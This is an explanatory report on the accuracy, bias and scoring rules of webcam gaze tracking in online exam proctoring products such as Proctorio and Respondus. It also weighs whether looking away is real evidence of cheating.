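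To estimate gaze, the program has to combine the direction of the head with the direction of the eyes relative to the head. If a student's head is turned 20° to the right and her eyes are turned 20° to the left relative to her head, she is looking straight ahead. A 6° error in head pose therefore causes a 6° error in gaze, unless another error cancels it.

Eye direction is hard to measure with a webcam. The eyeball's radius is about 12 mm, so a turn of 5° moves the pupil by only about 1 mm. Li and colleagues recorded students at 640 by 480 pixels. If a camera with that resolution has a 60° wide view and the student sits 60 cm away, each pixel covers about 1.1 mm of the student's face, so a one-pixel error in locating the pupil shifts the estimate by roughly 5°. Doubling the resolution halves this error, but only if the picture is sharp. *Eye Gaze Estimation Model Analysis* (2022) lists the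 need for high-resolution eye images as a practical limit of the older methods.

A learned method instead uses a neural network trained on pictures of people looking in known directions. From a new image of the face or eyes, the network predicts a horizontal and a vertical angle. It learns from the training pictures which features to use, and these can include the eyelids, shadows and head position as well as the pupil. Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, explain that such methods have become more common partly because they need only an ordinary camera, while geometric methods typically need personal calibration and special hardware.

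Zeng and colleagues offer one network that predicts a point on the screen directly and another that predicts a ray from each eye. To calculate where a ray meets the screen, the program needs the camera's position relative to the screen. A built-in laptop camera stays in a fixed place above the display, but a separate webcam could be anywhere.

Some software doesn't produce angles. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a university course that gave exam recordings to a general vision-language model, which processes pictures and text. Its output included lines such as "850-870 seconds: Sustained gaze shift". A student who disputes such a flag can't check how many degrees she turned or what the limit was, because the model supplied only a description.

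### How large the errors are

Researchers usually report angular error, the angle between the true and predicted directions of gaze, averaged over many images. If a student looks 10° to the right and the model predicts 4° to the right, the error for that image is 6°. The average doesn't show whether the errors scatter in all directions or shift one person's estimates the same way every time. A consistent shift matters more in an exam because it can make a student appear to break the same rule repeatedly.

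Measured accuracy depends heavily on the choice of test pictures. *OmniGaze* (2025) distinguishes in-domain tests, in which the training and test pictures come from the same collection, from cross-domain tests, which use a collection the model has not seen. Proctoring is closer to a cross-domain test. According to *EyeTheia* (2026), models often do poorly when the camera placement, viewing distance or screen shape differs from the training data.

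*Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a model built for monitoring drivers. Its average error was 4.23° on the benchmark it was trained for, but 6.93° on MPIIFaceGaze, a collection of laptop-webcam pictures of 15 people in everyday settings. A university that sees only the first figure will expect the software to be more accurate than it is likely to be for its students.

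Zeng and colleagues ran a test closer to a real exam. They asked 58 adults, none of whom had appeared in the training data, to look at points on a laptop screen, and did not calibrate the software for any of them. The two models missed by 5.8 cm and 7.8 cm on average. At 60 cm from the screen, those errors would be about 5.5° and 7.4°, though participants sat from 30 to 70 cm away. The average error was only about 2.3 cm for the person each model tracked most accurately, so a good demonstration on one staff member is little evidence of how accurate the software will be for a student.

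Other tests gave much larger errors. When Akgül and colleagues trained five models on the Gaze360 image collection and tested them on GazeCapture, four were off by 16° to 21° on average, depending on the model and the group of people. The fifth was off by about 40°, which makes it useless for this purpose. GazeCapture contains pictures taken with phones and tablets, so these figures don't apply directly to laptops. For a new person at a laptop without calibration, 6° to 8° is a reasonable estimate of the error for the better models, and a vendor that claims a smaller error should be able to produce a test on new people.

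### What a few degrees mean on a screen

At a viewing distance of 60 cm, an error of 5° near the middle of the screen moves the estimated point by about 5 cm, and one of 10° moves it by about 11 cm:

distance on the screen = 60 cm × tan(error)

Suppose a program flags any gaze more than 20° to the left or right of the screen's centre. A student has a laptop with a screen 31 cm wide, a common size, and the program always estimates her gaze to be 6° further right than it is. The table shows what happens when she looks to the right.

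| Where she looks | True angle | Estimated angle | Past the 20° limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the edge of the laptop screen | 7.4° | 13.4° | No |
| The edge of the laptop screen | 14.5° | 20.5° | Yes |
| The same edge, leaning in to 45 cm | 19.0° | 25.0° | Yes |
| The edge of a monitor 60 cm wide | 26.6° | 32.6° | Yes, even without the error |

She is still looking at the screen in all of these cases. The same error would let her look 26° to the left, about 14 cm beyond the edge of the laptop screen, before the estimate reached the limit. The software would flag her for reading the question but miss a glance at notes to her left.

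Vertical angles are also a problem because the camera usually sits above the screen. On this laptop, the last line of text may be about 18 cm below the camera. A student whose eyes are level with the camera and 60 cm from it has to look 17° down to read that line. If the program measures angles from the camera instead of the middle of the screen, she is already close to a 20° limit, and a downward error of 6° puts her past it.

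An exam board therefore needs to know the limit, the point from which the program measures it, and the screen size the program assumes. As with missed faces, a minimum time filters out brief random errors but not a constant error.

### Calibration and the offset inside the eye

Even a perfect measurement of the pupil would not give the exact line of sight. The eye appears to point roughly along its optical axis, which runs through the middle of its lens system. The line of sight runs to the fovea, the small area of sharpest vision at the back of the eye, which lies slightly to one side of that axis. The angle between the two lines, often called kappa, is usually a few degrees and varies from person to person. Zeng and colleagues list it among the likely reasons for the differences between their participants.

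In most people, each eye's line of sight points slightly further towards the nose than its optical axis does, so averaging the two eyes' directions cancels much of the horizontal offset. A network can also learn the average offset of the people in its training data, but it can't correct for how far one student differs from that average.

Calibration measures this difference. The student looks at known points on the screen, and the program compares its estimates with the true positions. If the estimates are all about 6° too far to the right, it subtracts 6° from later ones. *Analyzing Anti-Cheating Gaze-Tracking Programs* (Bukvic and Zhao, 2023) describes a browser plug-in, E-Proctor, that uses nine points. With points at the edges as well as in the middle, a program can also correct errors that grow towards the sides.

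Gleim and colleagues' patent describes one procedure with calibration and one without. In the first, the software asks the student to look at a reference, calculates where the screen is relative to her gaze, and later asks her to look at further references. In the second, the software would "assume typical parameters for a person at a typical distance from a computer". It then collects a pattern of gaze positions, subtracts an expected pattern, and flags the difference if it is large enough. The patent describes a design and doesn't establish which procedure any product uses, so a student's adviser could ask whether the software was calibrated to the student.

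Calibration reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Deployment-Oriented Session-wise Meta-Calibration for Landmark-Based Webcam Gaze Tracking* (2026) tested a method that calibrates briefly at the start of each session. On people outside the training data, its error was 0.83°, or about 13%, lower than that of a simpler calibrated method, which implies a remaining error of between 5° and 6°. This error is a root mean square, which weights large errors more heavily, so it isn't directly comparable with the averages above.

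A calibration also becomes less accurate over time. *WEBEYETRACK* (2025) compares accuracy at the start and end of a 20-minute session and shows how the estimates drift. Exams often last much longer, and a student may push the laptop back, slump in her chair or put on her glasses, so a calibration from the first minute may no longer fit in the second hour. A dishonest student could also spoil the calibration by deliberately looking beside the points.

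### Cameras and monitors in unusual places

Camera position can cause larger errors than face shape, and the direction of those errors is easy to predict. Stapleton and Blanchard (2022) observe in *Side-Facing Cameras and Remote Proctoring Integrity* that head and gaze tracking in proctoring products relies on a camera in front of the student. They had students place a webcam about 45° to one side so that it also showed their hands and keyboard. A program that assumes the camera is at the middle of the screen would record a student facing her work as turned about 45° the whole time.

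In another arrangement, Stapleton and Blanchard put the camera behind the screen and at least 15 cm above the student's line of sight. With the camera 15 cm up and 60 cm away, a student looking straight ahead would appear to be looking about 14° down. If the camera is instead 20 cm below the text, a student reading from the same distance would appear to be looking 18° up. These angles come from geometry alone, because they surveyed students about the arrangements and did not test how accurately any software handled them.

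A second monitor causes the same trouble when the webcam stays on the laptop. If the exam is on a monitor whose centre is 50 cm to the side of the camera, the student looks about 40° away from the camera to read it. In the recording, she will seem to face to one side for most of the exam, with occasional looks towards the camera. A reviewer who doesn't know where the monitor stood may suspect she was reading notes.

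Lighting also affects accuracy. *Gaze4HRI* (2026) tested existing models on about 50 people at four levels of light. Models trained on the ETH-XGaze dataset stayed accurate at all four. Two others, MCGaze and GaT, did best at one level and made larger errors when the room was darker or brighter. Training data can therefore affect whether estimates are worse during an evening exam than a morning one.

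### Glasses, eyelids and eye conditions

Much less evidence exists about the student's own eyes. Zeng and colleagues say glasses prescriptions probably cause constant errors for some people, but don't report separate results for participants with glasses. The effects in the table below are inferred from optics and geometry, not from tests on people with these conditions.

| Condition | Plausible effect on the estimate |
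|---|---|
| Strong glasses for short sight | The eye and its movements look smaller, so the estimate falls short of the true turn |
| Strong glasses for long sight | The eye and its movements look larger, so the estimate goes too far |
| Reflection on a lens | If it hides one side of the pupil, the estimate shifts towards the other side; if it hides the whole pupil, the result is unpredictable |
| Upper eyelid that covers part of the iris, by its natural shape or because it droops | The visible part of the iris has a lower centre, so the gaze appears lower |
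| Strabismus (the eyes don't point the same way) | The estimate shifts towards the direction of the turned eye |
| Nystagmus (the eyes make involuntary, repeated movements) | The estimate jumps from frame to frame |
| Artificial eye | The estimate falls short of the movement of the seeing eye |
| Facial paralysis or a facial difference | Displaced landmarks cause a constant error whose direction depends on the face |

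If strabismus turns one eye 20° outwards while the other looks at the screen, a program that averages the two eyes' directions will be off by 10°. *GazeFlow* (Chandra, Navneet and Zhang, 2026) reports that strabismus affects 2% to 4% of people, so a course with 300 students would have about 6 to 12 of them on average, though many will have a deviation smaller than 20°. In some people, it comes and goes and is worse when they are tired, so the errors could begin late in the exam and might look like a change in behaviour.

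Chandra and colleagues built a webcam tool that helps people notice when one of their eyes drifts. Six people with intermittent strabismus tried it and described their experience. A proctoring program could mistake the same drift for a glance off the screen, but the trial can't show how often that would happen.

Gleim and colleagues base their patented system on the idea that a student is "very likely" cheating if the eyes wander or stay completely still. This is a problem for students with an artificial eye, which may hardly move, or with nystagmus, which moves the eyes involuntarily. If the program averages both eyes and the artificial one stays still, a 10° movement of the other eye is measured as 5°. Calibrating for each person's pattern can correct this, unless the program rejects the pattern as invalid.

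People with nystagmus often turn their heads to an angle at which their eyes are steadier. A program that measures only head pose may therefore flag them for keeping their heads turned, while one that measures gaze has to handle rapid jumps in eye position. Facial paralysis can affect both kinds of program because a drooping mouth corner or eyelid moves landmarks on one side only. The nose example above suggests that a shift of a few millimetres could matter when the program uses few landmarks.

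A student with one of these conditions and her university can make a short recording in which she looks at marked points on her usual screen, then run it through the software. If the estimates are wrong in the same direction as in the disputed recording, that is much better evidence than a general claim about the condition. The comparison requires the estimates themselves, which a report listing only "looked away" doesn't include.

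### An audit of OpenCV pupil detection

Researchers have measured differences between men and women in pupil detection, an earlier step. *Accuracy and Fairness in Pupil Detection Algorithm* (Kulkarni, Patil and colleagues, 2021) audited a method built with OpenCV, the free library that also supplied the Haar cascades. Another program first finds the face and crops the eyes. The method then checks for a blink, separates dark pixels from light ones, and takes the centre of the dark area as the pupil. Kulkarni and colleagues counted a result as correct if it fell within a certain distance of a centre marked by hand. That distance depended on the size of the face.

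On group photographs, the method was correct for 89.4% of the 284 faces labelled male in the audit and 82.8% of the 338 labelled "non-male". On 67,234 pictures of celebrities, the figures were 92.6% and 90.5%. The labels came from people's appearance or from public information about them, and the audit did not establish why the results differed.

The statistical test in the audit makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Kulkarni and colleagues repeatedly sampled the same photographs and treated the sample averages as separate observations, which produced an enormous test value. In a standard comparison, the two percentages for the group photographs still differ by about 2.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The gap on the celebrity pictures is smaller but more certain because that collection is so large.

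The size of the gap depended partly on a setting that the developer chooses. The method decides whether a pixel is dark by comparing it with its neighbours, and the setting controls how large that neighbourhood is. On the group photographs, the gap between male and other faces was 10.3 percentage points with a small neighbourhood and 5.5 points with a medium one. The medium neighbourhood also gave the highest overall accuracy. A developer who doesn't check the results for each group could nearly double the gap without noticing.

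The audit assumed that both eyes were visible and that nobody wore sunglasses or a hat. It doesn't cover exams directly. A pupil found in the wrong place in one frame needn't lead to a flag, and the audit doesn't report the direction of the errors. When the method detects a blink, it records the pupil's position as (0, 0), the corner of the picture. A program built on the method that failed to discard this value would register each detected blink as a sudden eye movement. The blink check uses the ratio of the eye opening's height to its width, so naturally narrow eyes or a drooping lid could plausibly trigger it.

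### Gaze models and ethnicity

Akgül and colleagues describe their 2026 study as the first extensive test of fairness in learned gaze estimation. They used a program to label the people in the Gaze360 and GazeCapture datasets by gender and as Caucasian, Asian or Afro-American, and a person then checked the labels. Caucasian people made up 60% of the pictures in Gaze360, and Afro-American people less than 7%.

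On Gaze360, all five models' errors were 0.8° to 1.5° larger for Afro-American people than for Caucasian people. On GazeCapture, which the models had not seen in training, the average errors were as follows.

| Model | Caucasian | Asian | Afro-American |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossGaze | 16.8° | 17.6° | 21.2° |
| L2CS-Net | 18.1° | 17.5° | 19.7° |
| PureGaze | 16.4° | 16.4° | 18.6° |
| GazeTR | 19.5° | 16.6° | 20.0° |
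| MCGaze | 40.8° | 41.8° | 37.7° |

Excluding MCGaze, whose estimates are too poor to use, errors were again largest for Afro-American people. The gap ranged from half a degree for GazeTR to 4.4° for CrossGaze, which corresponds to nearly 5 cm on a screen 60 cm away. Errors were not consistently larger for Asian people, and two of the four usable models did better for them than for Caucasian people. Gender differences were mostly small. On Gaze360, errors were slightly larger for men, the reverse of the result for pupil detection.

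Akgül and colleagues calculated statistical significance from individual frames. Many frames come from the same person, so their tests understate the real uncertainty. The repeated pattern across models is better evidence than any single test value, though it comes from the same two collections each time.

Akgül and colleagues also tried to narrow the gaps by giving underrepresented groups more weight in training. This helped one model, PureGaze, fairly consistently on Gaze360, but no method worked for all models. Training CrossGaze on duplicate pictures of the smaller groups widened its gap between Caucasian and Afro-American people on Gaze360 from 0.8° to 1.5°. One possible reason is that the eyes have less contrast in some of the pictures, and repeating a dark, unclear picture adds no new detail about where the person is looking. They did not test eye conditions, and they suggest age as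 a subject for later work.

### Duolingo's gaze plot

Duolingo runs an English test that people take at home, and a proctor reviews the recording afterwards. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* describes a gaze chart that Duolingo's researchers built for these proctors, with one point for each analysed frame. If a proctor sees a suspicious glance, she can select the area around that frame's point, and the video timeline highlights all the other moments when the test taker looked in a similar direction.

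The tool doesn't calibrate for the student or the camera, so the chart shows directions but not places on the screen. The missing calibration matters less for a person comparing points than it would for an automatic limit. If all the estimates are 6° too far to the right, every point shifts by the same amount, and repeated glances at something beside the laptop may still form a separate cluster. The proctor has to find out what caused the cluster, since a second monitor or a clock could produce one too.

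The researchers wrote that nobody should use the chart alone to decide whether a test taker looked away, and that they expected the model to "perform poorly" without a human because it lacked calibration. Eleven proctors tried the tool on 300 recorded tests and rated it positively, including for their confidence that its information was correct, but these ratings don't measure the tool's accuracy.

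To measure accuracy, the researchers planned to compare proctors without the chart, proctors with it, and a program that applied a fixed limit to the predictions. A group of proctors would then vote on every stretch of video that any of the three had marked. The researchers acknowledged that a glance all three missed would never be voted on, so the share of glances each one caught would look higher than it was. They suggested that a controlled exam with careful measurements of the camera and screen would give better reference data.

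In 2024 this experiment was still the next step. *When Machines Mislead* (Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee, 2025) mentions the tool as an example of software that flags looking away, but its experiment concerns signals that someone is copying text while typing. In May 2026, Duolingo said on its blog that a human proctor reviews every test session with help from AI. Neither publication gives an accuracy figure for the gaze estimates.

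## Combining events into a suspicion score

A program that estimates head angles six times a second produces about 43,000 readings in a two-hour exam, too many for a person to review one by one. The software therefore reduces them to a list of events, and some products then turn the list into a score for the whole session. Someone has to choose the rules for both steps, and different rules can give the same recording a different score.

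### From readings to events

An event rule usually combines a limit with a minimum duration, and sometimes with a count. Suppose the limit is 20° and the minimum is five seconds. A student looks 25° to the left for four seconds, back at the screen for half a second, and left again for four seconds. Neither look is long enough to count, but if the program ignores interruptions shorter than a second, it joins them into one 8.5-second look and records an event.

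Developers can base such limits on data. *Monitoring Viewer Attention During Online Ads* (2025) tuned its limits on head angles using a set of gaze recordings. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) uses no webcam and labels students as high-risk if they copied text, right-clicked or left the exam window on at least five of 25 questions. That cut-off lies just above a gap in the 52 students' results, so moving it slightly would change few labels. An exam board can ask a proctoring vendor to justify its limits with similar evidence.

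The score also depends on how the software counts events. Li and colleagues' experimental system counts each analysed frame without a face as a separate disappearance, so a cup that hides a student's face for five seconds adds 30 disappearances.

The system then rescales the counts for each question, so that the student with the most disappearances gets 1 and the student with the fewest gets 0. It does the same for abnormal head poses, copying and pasting, and leaving and re-entering the exam page. The risk score is the sum of the four results, each multiplied by a weight that starts at 1. If nobody else's face disappeared on that question, the student with the cup gets a full point, as much as whoever left the exam page most often. Some student will usually get a 1 even if the whole class is honest. Li and colleagues included video playback for checking such cases, and in one of their examples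 the abnormal head poses came from a student having a drink.

### How Proctorio calculates its suspicion level

Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, document the settings used in a trial at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Proctorio combines two kinds of measure:

- **Frame metrics** each have a weight. There are eight: navigating away, keystrokes, copying and pasting, resizing the browser, audio levels, head and eye movement, more than one face, and leaving the room.
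- **Abnormalities** compare the student with the rest of the class. The instructor can only switch each one on or off.

The suspicion score ranges from 0 to 100. By default, a score up to 35 is low, 36 to 59 is medium, and 60 or more is high.

The suspicion level roughly reflects the percentage of the recording that contains suspicious or abnormal behaviour, according to *Technology Evaluation Report* (Englund, 2018), a review of a pilot at the University of British Columbia. A level of 60 therefore doesn't mean a 60% chance that the student cheated. A Proctorio gradebook guide describes the level as a "quick calculation" based on suspicious frames and abnormal behaviour. Neither source gives a formula, so a student can't recompute her level from the list of incidents.

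The defaults are also unclear. Proctorio's blog gives a starting value of zero, but the default profile at Twente gave a weight of 1 to every frame metric except keystrokes. The product may have changed, or the two sources may mean different things by "default". Only the technical abnormalities, such as unusual start times or exam duration, are on at first in both the Twente profile and MeasureUp's *How to understand the proctoring report*, a guide from a testing company that uses Proctorio. An instructor therefore has to switch on the class comparison for head and eye movement.

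### The same recording under different settings

Bergmans and colleagues had 30 students sit a mock exam, and some had to restart, which produced 40 recorded attempts. They scored each attempt with the default profile and with two stricter ones. The audio profile raised the weight of sound from 1 to 3 and compared sound levels with the class. The keystroke profile gave more weight to typing and copying, and compared these, as well as mouse movement, scrolling and clicking, with the class. The number of attempts in each band changed as follows.

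| Suspicion level | Default profile | Audio profile | Keystroke profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 35) | 26 | 3 | 2 |
| Medium (36–59) | 14 | 28 | 31 |
| High (60 or more) | 0 | 9 | 7 |

One honest student, listed as Test30, had a level of 37 with the default profile, 60 with the audio profile and 59 with the keystroke profile. The threshold for high was 60, so the same recording was high with the audio profile and medium with the other two. Head and eye movement had a weight of 1 in all three profiles, so the 60 is not a sign that the student looked away a lot.

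The student's rank also rose, from 10th of the 40 attempts to joint 8th. Bergmans and colleagues cite advice from Eindhoven University of Technology that someone should always review the top 20% of suspicion levels, which here means eight attempts. Either stricter profile would have put this honest student among them.

The researchers knew who had cheated and tuned the stricter profiles to catch those students, but most still escaped detection. They also tried to build a separate profile for each cheating student. Two of these students reached the top 20% after the researchers increased one weight and added one or two class comparisons. A teacher who already suspects a student could, perhaps without meaning to, keep trying settings until that student's name moves up the list.

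Changing the settings after an exam is normal practice. Temple University's *Proctorio Best Practices and Recommended Settings* (2021) explains that the software calculates every metric for every image, even when the setting is off, so it can recalculate the suspicion level when an instructor changes a weight. Oregon State University's *Proctorio Gradebook Guidance* suggests that an instructor whose students are all flagged lower the weights, for example for sound if the students' homes are noisy, and then look at the recalculated scores. Ideally, only a few will still need review.

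In the British Columbia pilot, Proctorio gave very high suspicion levels, sometimes to most of the class, but instructors found no cheating when they watched the recordings. One attributed this to "fidgeting not cheating". Some lowered the sensitivity after the exam but found it hard to remove the false alarms without losing the flags they wanted. One instructor wanted to know when students left the camera's view, but had turned down the sensitivity to head and eye movement because the exams were open-book.

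Lowering the weight of a behaviour saves review time, and it is reasonable when the exam allows that behaviour. But if an instructor keeps adjusting the weights until only a few students stand out, the number of flagged students mostly reflects how many recordings the instructor is willing to watch, and a few students would be flagged even if the whole class were honest.

Anyone judging a suspicion level should therefore ask which weights and on/off settings produced it, and whether anyone changed them after the exam. Proctorio can export the incident log, abnormalities and exam settings as a PDF, but only the summary page is compulsory. The behaviour weights are a separate group of settings, so a dated screenshot of them would help.

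### Respondus's review priority

Respondus sorts sessions into low, medium and high priority, using the webcam video, data from the device and network, and the student's interaction with the exam. The company says it applies weights and other adjustments but does not list them. A Respondus patent, *Systems and methods for assessing data collected by automated proctoring* (Smetters, 2023), gives more detail. Its point values are examples and may differ from those in the current product.

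| What the software measures | Points | Lowest priority allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Face found for 50–70% of the exam | 3 | Medium |
| Face found for less than 50% of the exam | 4 | High |
| One absence of 16–40 seconds | 1 | None |
| One absence of 61–90 seconds | 2 | Medium |
| One absence of more than 90 seconds | 0.5 for every 30 seconds | High |

A total of 3.5 points or less is low, 4 to 6.5 is medium, and 7 or more is high. Long exams produce more accidental events, so the software subtracts points for duration, such as 1.5 for a two-hour exam. The last column overrides the total.

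Suppose a student takes a two-hour exam in a dim room. The software detects her face only 45% of the time, but each gap lasts less than 25 seconds and the software still detects movement, so the gaps add no points. She gets 4 points for the low detection rate, minus 1.5 for duration. Her total of 2.5 would normally mean low priority, but a detection rate below 50% automatically makes her priority high. Another student leaves the room for 80 seconds and has no other events. She gets 2 points minus 1.5, and the length of her absence raises her priority to medium. The teacher's list therefore ranks the first student above the second, even though the first never left her chair.

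This is partly deliberate. Smetters intends the score to identify both possible violations and recordings too poor to analyse, and McMaster University's *How do I interpret the Respondus LockDown Browser priority report?* tells instructors that the priority measures both. The patent also proposes a separate measure of video quality, which would help a teacher tell a bad recording from suspicious behaviour.

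The patent also suggests a "racial detection feature" that would lower the final score for people with dark skin when the video has contrast problems. Smetters doesn't say how large the reduction would be or whether it could override a forced high priority. Even if it did, the teacher would still see the false "missing" flags on the timeline.

Percentages are also unreliable in short sessions. University of Houston's *How to Review Test Videos with Respondus Monitor* warns that tests lasting under a minute, most likely practice exams, often get a high review priority. Half a minute spent adjusting a laptop could take up more than half of such a test.

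Respondus's priorities also depend on whether the instructor chooses strict, standard or relaxed sensitivity, a setting that affects the flags as well. Respondus says that with the relaxed setting, the software is less likely to report a student as missing when part of her face is out of view but the software can still detect her. Software updates can also affect the priority. When Respondus announced that its false positive rate had fallen by 80% in a year, it added that the system could now put more weight on flagged events, so a "medium" priority from before that update may not mean the same as one from after it.

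### Comparing a student with the class

Proctorio's abnormalities highlight students whose behaviour differs significantly from that of the class. The customer guides don't say how large the difference must be, so the numbers in this example are invented. Students in a class glance away from the screen 8 times per ten minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The software flags anyone more than two standard deviations above the average:

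limit = 8 + 2 × 4 = 16 glances per ten minutes

A student who habitually glances away 18 times per ten minutes is over the limit. Her count will vary between exams, but the software will flag her in most of them, whether or not she cheats. The table compares her with a student who habitually glances away at an average rate. It assumes that the glances come at random times and the class figures stay the same.

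| Length of recording | Chance of a flag with a habit of 8 | Chance of a flag with a habit of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.4% | 62% |
| 1 hour | Almost none | 87% |
| 2 hours | Almost none | 95% |

A longer recording averages out random variation, so the average student is less likely to exceed the limit by chance. It doesn't protect the student with the habit, because her true rate is above the limit and a longer recording brings her measured rate closer to it. Her flags are a systematic error, one that pushes the result in the same direction every time, and more data only makes it more consistent.

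The same applies to repeated exams. If four courses flag her, a disciplinary panel may see a pattern of cheating, but all four flags could come from one habit. A recording of her working under supervision would be more informative, because it would show how often she looks away when she has nothing to copy from. The rest of the exam recording can also help, if she glances away as often on easy questions as on hard ones. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* describes a course that kept only the flagged segments, joined into one video, and deleted the originals to protect privacy, so a flagged student couldn't make this comparison.

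Comparing students with their class can also hide cheating. Suppose 40% of the students read from notes and look away 24 times per ten minutes, while the others look away 8 times. The average rises to 14.4 and the standard deviation to nearly 8, so the limit is about 30 and nobody exceeds it. In the Twente trial, Bergmans and colleagues could not raise one cheating student's rank enough because his head and eye movement was too similar to everyone else's.

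### Why small classes give unstable results

Proctorio's gradebook guide says the software needs more than three attempts to calculate abnormalities, and advises instructors not to use them until everyone has finished. Until then, a student's level can change when a classmate submits an exam. Oregon State University warns that the environmental comparisons may not be helpful in small courses, even after all students have finished.

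With few students, the estimated standard deviation can be far from the true one. If the true value is 4 and the counts follow a bell curve, an estimate from five students will usually fall between 1.4 and 6.7. Even with the average fixed at 8, the limit could be anywhere from 11 to 21 glances per ten minutes. The student who usually glances 18 times would be well over the limit in one small class and under it in another. With 100 students, the limit would usually fall between 15 and 17.

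The result also depends on whether the software includes the student's own count in the class average and standard deviation. Suppose four students glance away 8 times each and a fifth does so 100 times. If the software includes her, the average is 26 and the standard deviation is 41, which puts the limit at about 109, so the software does not flag her. If it leaves her out, the standard deviation is zero and the limit is 8, so even a ninth glance would put her over it.

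## Asking whether looking away is evidence of cheating

Even if the software correctly detects that a student looked 30° to the left for five seconds and flags the right moment on the timeline, the teacher still doesn't know why she looked there. How much the look counts against her depends on how much more often cheating students look away than honest ones.

### The case for treating a look as evidence

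It makes sense for vendors to track gaze because a student who copies from notes, a phone or a helper usually has to look away from the screen, and the software records that movement.

A clock or a noise in the hall can make a student look to the side, and almost everyone does so during a two-hour exam, so one look is weak evidence of cheating. Repeated looks at the same spot are stronger evidence, because a student reading from notes has to keep going back to them, while idle looks should be scattered around the room. Duolingo's gaze chart relies on this idea.

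Some invented figures show the difference:

| Behaviour in a two-hour exam | Students reading notes | Honest students | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks off-screen for three seconds at least once | 95% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Returns to the same off-screen spot ten times | 60% | 10% | 6 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the behaviour should multiply the odds that a student is cheating. It isn't the chance that she is cheating, which also depends on how common cheating is in the class.

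The ratio of 6 falls if honest students have a reason to look at one spot. If the exam allows scratch paper and 40% of honest students keep looking back at theirs, the ratio drops to 1.5. Ten looks at one spot also don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence, since a clock there would explain all of them.

### People look away to think

Psychologists have found that looking away is an unreliable sign of lying, although many people take it as one. Thinking is a much more ordinary explanation. Glenberg and colleagues (1998) reported five experiments in *Averting the Gaze Disengages the Environment and Facilitates Remembering*. They found that people often looked away when asked moderately difficult questions, and did so more as the questions got harder.

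*Visual distraction during word-list retrieval does not consistently disrupt memory* (Rae and Perfect, 2014) describes the one of these experiments most like an online exam. Glenberg's team filmed people sitting alone in a laboratory and typing answers to general-knowledge questions of increasing difficulty. Again they looked away more often as the questions got harder, even though no one else was in the room to avoid looking at.

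Rae and Perfect also cite an experiment with children that separated the social reasons for looking away from the mental ones. A researcher questioned 36 eight-year-olds, 19 in person and 17 over a live video link. Teachers had rated the 108 questions as easy, medium or hard. The table shows what share of their thinking time, from the end of the question to the start of the answer, the children spent looking away from the questioner's face.

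| Question | Face to face | Video link |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 41% |
| Medium | 71% | 62% |
| Hard | 77% | 67% |

The children looked away less over video, so part of the habit is probably social. But looking away increased by about 26 percentage points from easy to hard questions in both settings. *Effects of social gaze on visual-spatial imagination* cites an observational study in which adults talking to an interviewer on a screen also looked away more often when thinking or speaking than when listening. The children's percentages don't apply to a written exam, though, where students have no face to look away from and have to keep reading the screen.

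A student might look away mainly on the hard questions to consult notes or to try to remember the answer. An exam board should therefore be careful about treating this pattern as strong evidence of cheating.

The direction of a look may help a little in telling thinking from cheating. *Gaze direction as a facial cue of memory retrieval state* reports that people tended to look upward when recalling facts, recalling events from their own lives or holding information in mind. Notes and phones are more often beside or below a laptop than above it, so an upward look is easier to explain as thinking. A downward look is still ambiguous, because in one experiment 39% of looks during recall of personal memories pointed slightly downward.

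Researchers who study online learning don't assume that a look away shows what a learner was doing. In *Characterizing Learners' Complex Attentional States During Online Multimedia Learning*, software marked every look away of at least two seconds. Assistants then showed the learners 15-second segments from the screen, the webcam and a camera that recorded the learner's own view, and asked what they had been doing. A proctoring reviewer usually can't see what the student was looking at, and may never ask her what she was doing.

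### Whether looking away improves the answer

The usual explanation for why people look away while thinking is that their surroundings compete for their attention, and looking away leaves more of it for the question. If so, a rule against looking away could make an exam harder. The evidence for this is mixed.

Researchers trained five-year-olds to look away more during questioning, and the children's answers became more accurate. Rae and Perfect review five experiments in which people recalled an event they had watched. Those told to close their eyes gave fewer wrong details than those given no instruction, and recalled more correct ones by an average of 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect.

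Rae and Perfect's own results were less encouraging. Glenberg's team had found that people recalled slightly fewer words from the middle of a list while watching a silent Charlie Chaplin film than while looking at a picture of a sunset. Rae and Perfect replaced the film and the sunset with a flickering and a still pattern of black and white squares. In their first experiment, with 37 people, the flicker reduced recall of the middle words but not of those at the beginning or end. Two further experiments, with 64 and 36 people, did not reproduce this effect.

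*Effects of distraction on memory and cognition*, a commentary on such experiments, gives another reason for doubt by noting that people who had to do a demanding second task while recalling words remembered nearly as many as usual. Some of the benefit of looking away may also come from not seeing a live face. In one experiment that Rae and Perfect describe, people did worse on a visual imagination task while holding eye contact with the experimenter than while looking at the experimenter's photograph or closing their eyes.

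An adviser defending a student can safely say that honest people look away more when a question is hard. The defence doesn't depend on the less certain claim that the student needed to look away to answer well.

### How a disability can trigger a rule

Some students move or look away more than others for reasons unrelated to how hard the questions are. The table lists movements that doctors recognise as features of several conditions, or that commonly accompany them, though not everyone with a given condition has them. The last column is an inference from the kinds of rules that proctoring products use, not a count of actual flags.

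| Condition | Movement that may go with it | What the software may flag |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD | Fidgeting, shifting in the seat, looking at things in the room | Head movement, looking away, leaving the picture |
| Autism | Stimming, which means repeated movements or sounds such as rocking or hand-flapping | Head movement, sound, a missing face |
| Tic disorders | Sudden blinks, eye-rolling, head jerks or sounds | Looking away or sound, unless the tic is shorter than the minimum duration |
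| Anxiety | Restlessness, shifting eyes, changes of posture | Looking away, head movement |
| Low vision | Leaning close to the screen, turning the head to use the part of the eye that sees best, magnifying the text | A missing or partly hidden face, a turned head, use of other software |
| Chronic pain | Changing position, standing up, taking medicine | Head movement, a missing face |

These flags can occur even when the software estimates gaze correctly, so they add to the errors that some eye conditions cause in the estimate. If the software compares students with their class, it can flag a student whose movements consistently differ from the others' in exam after exam.

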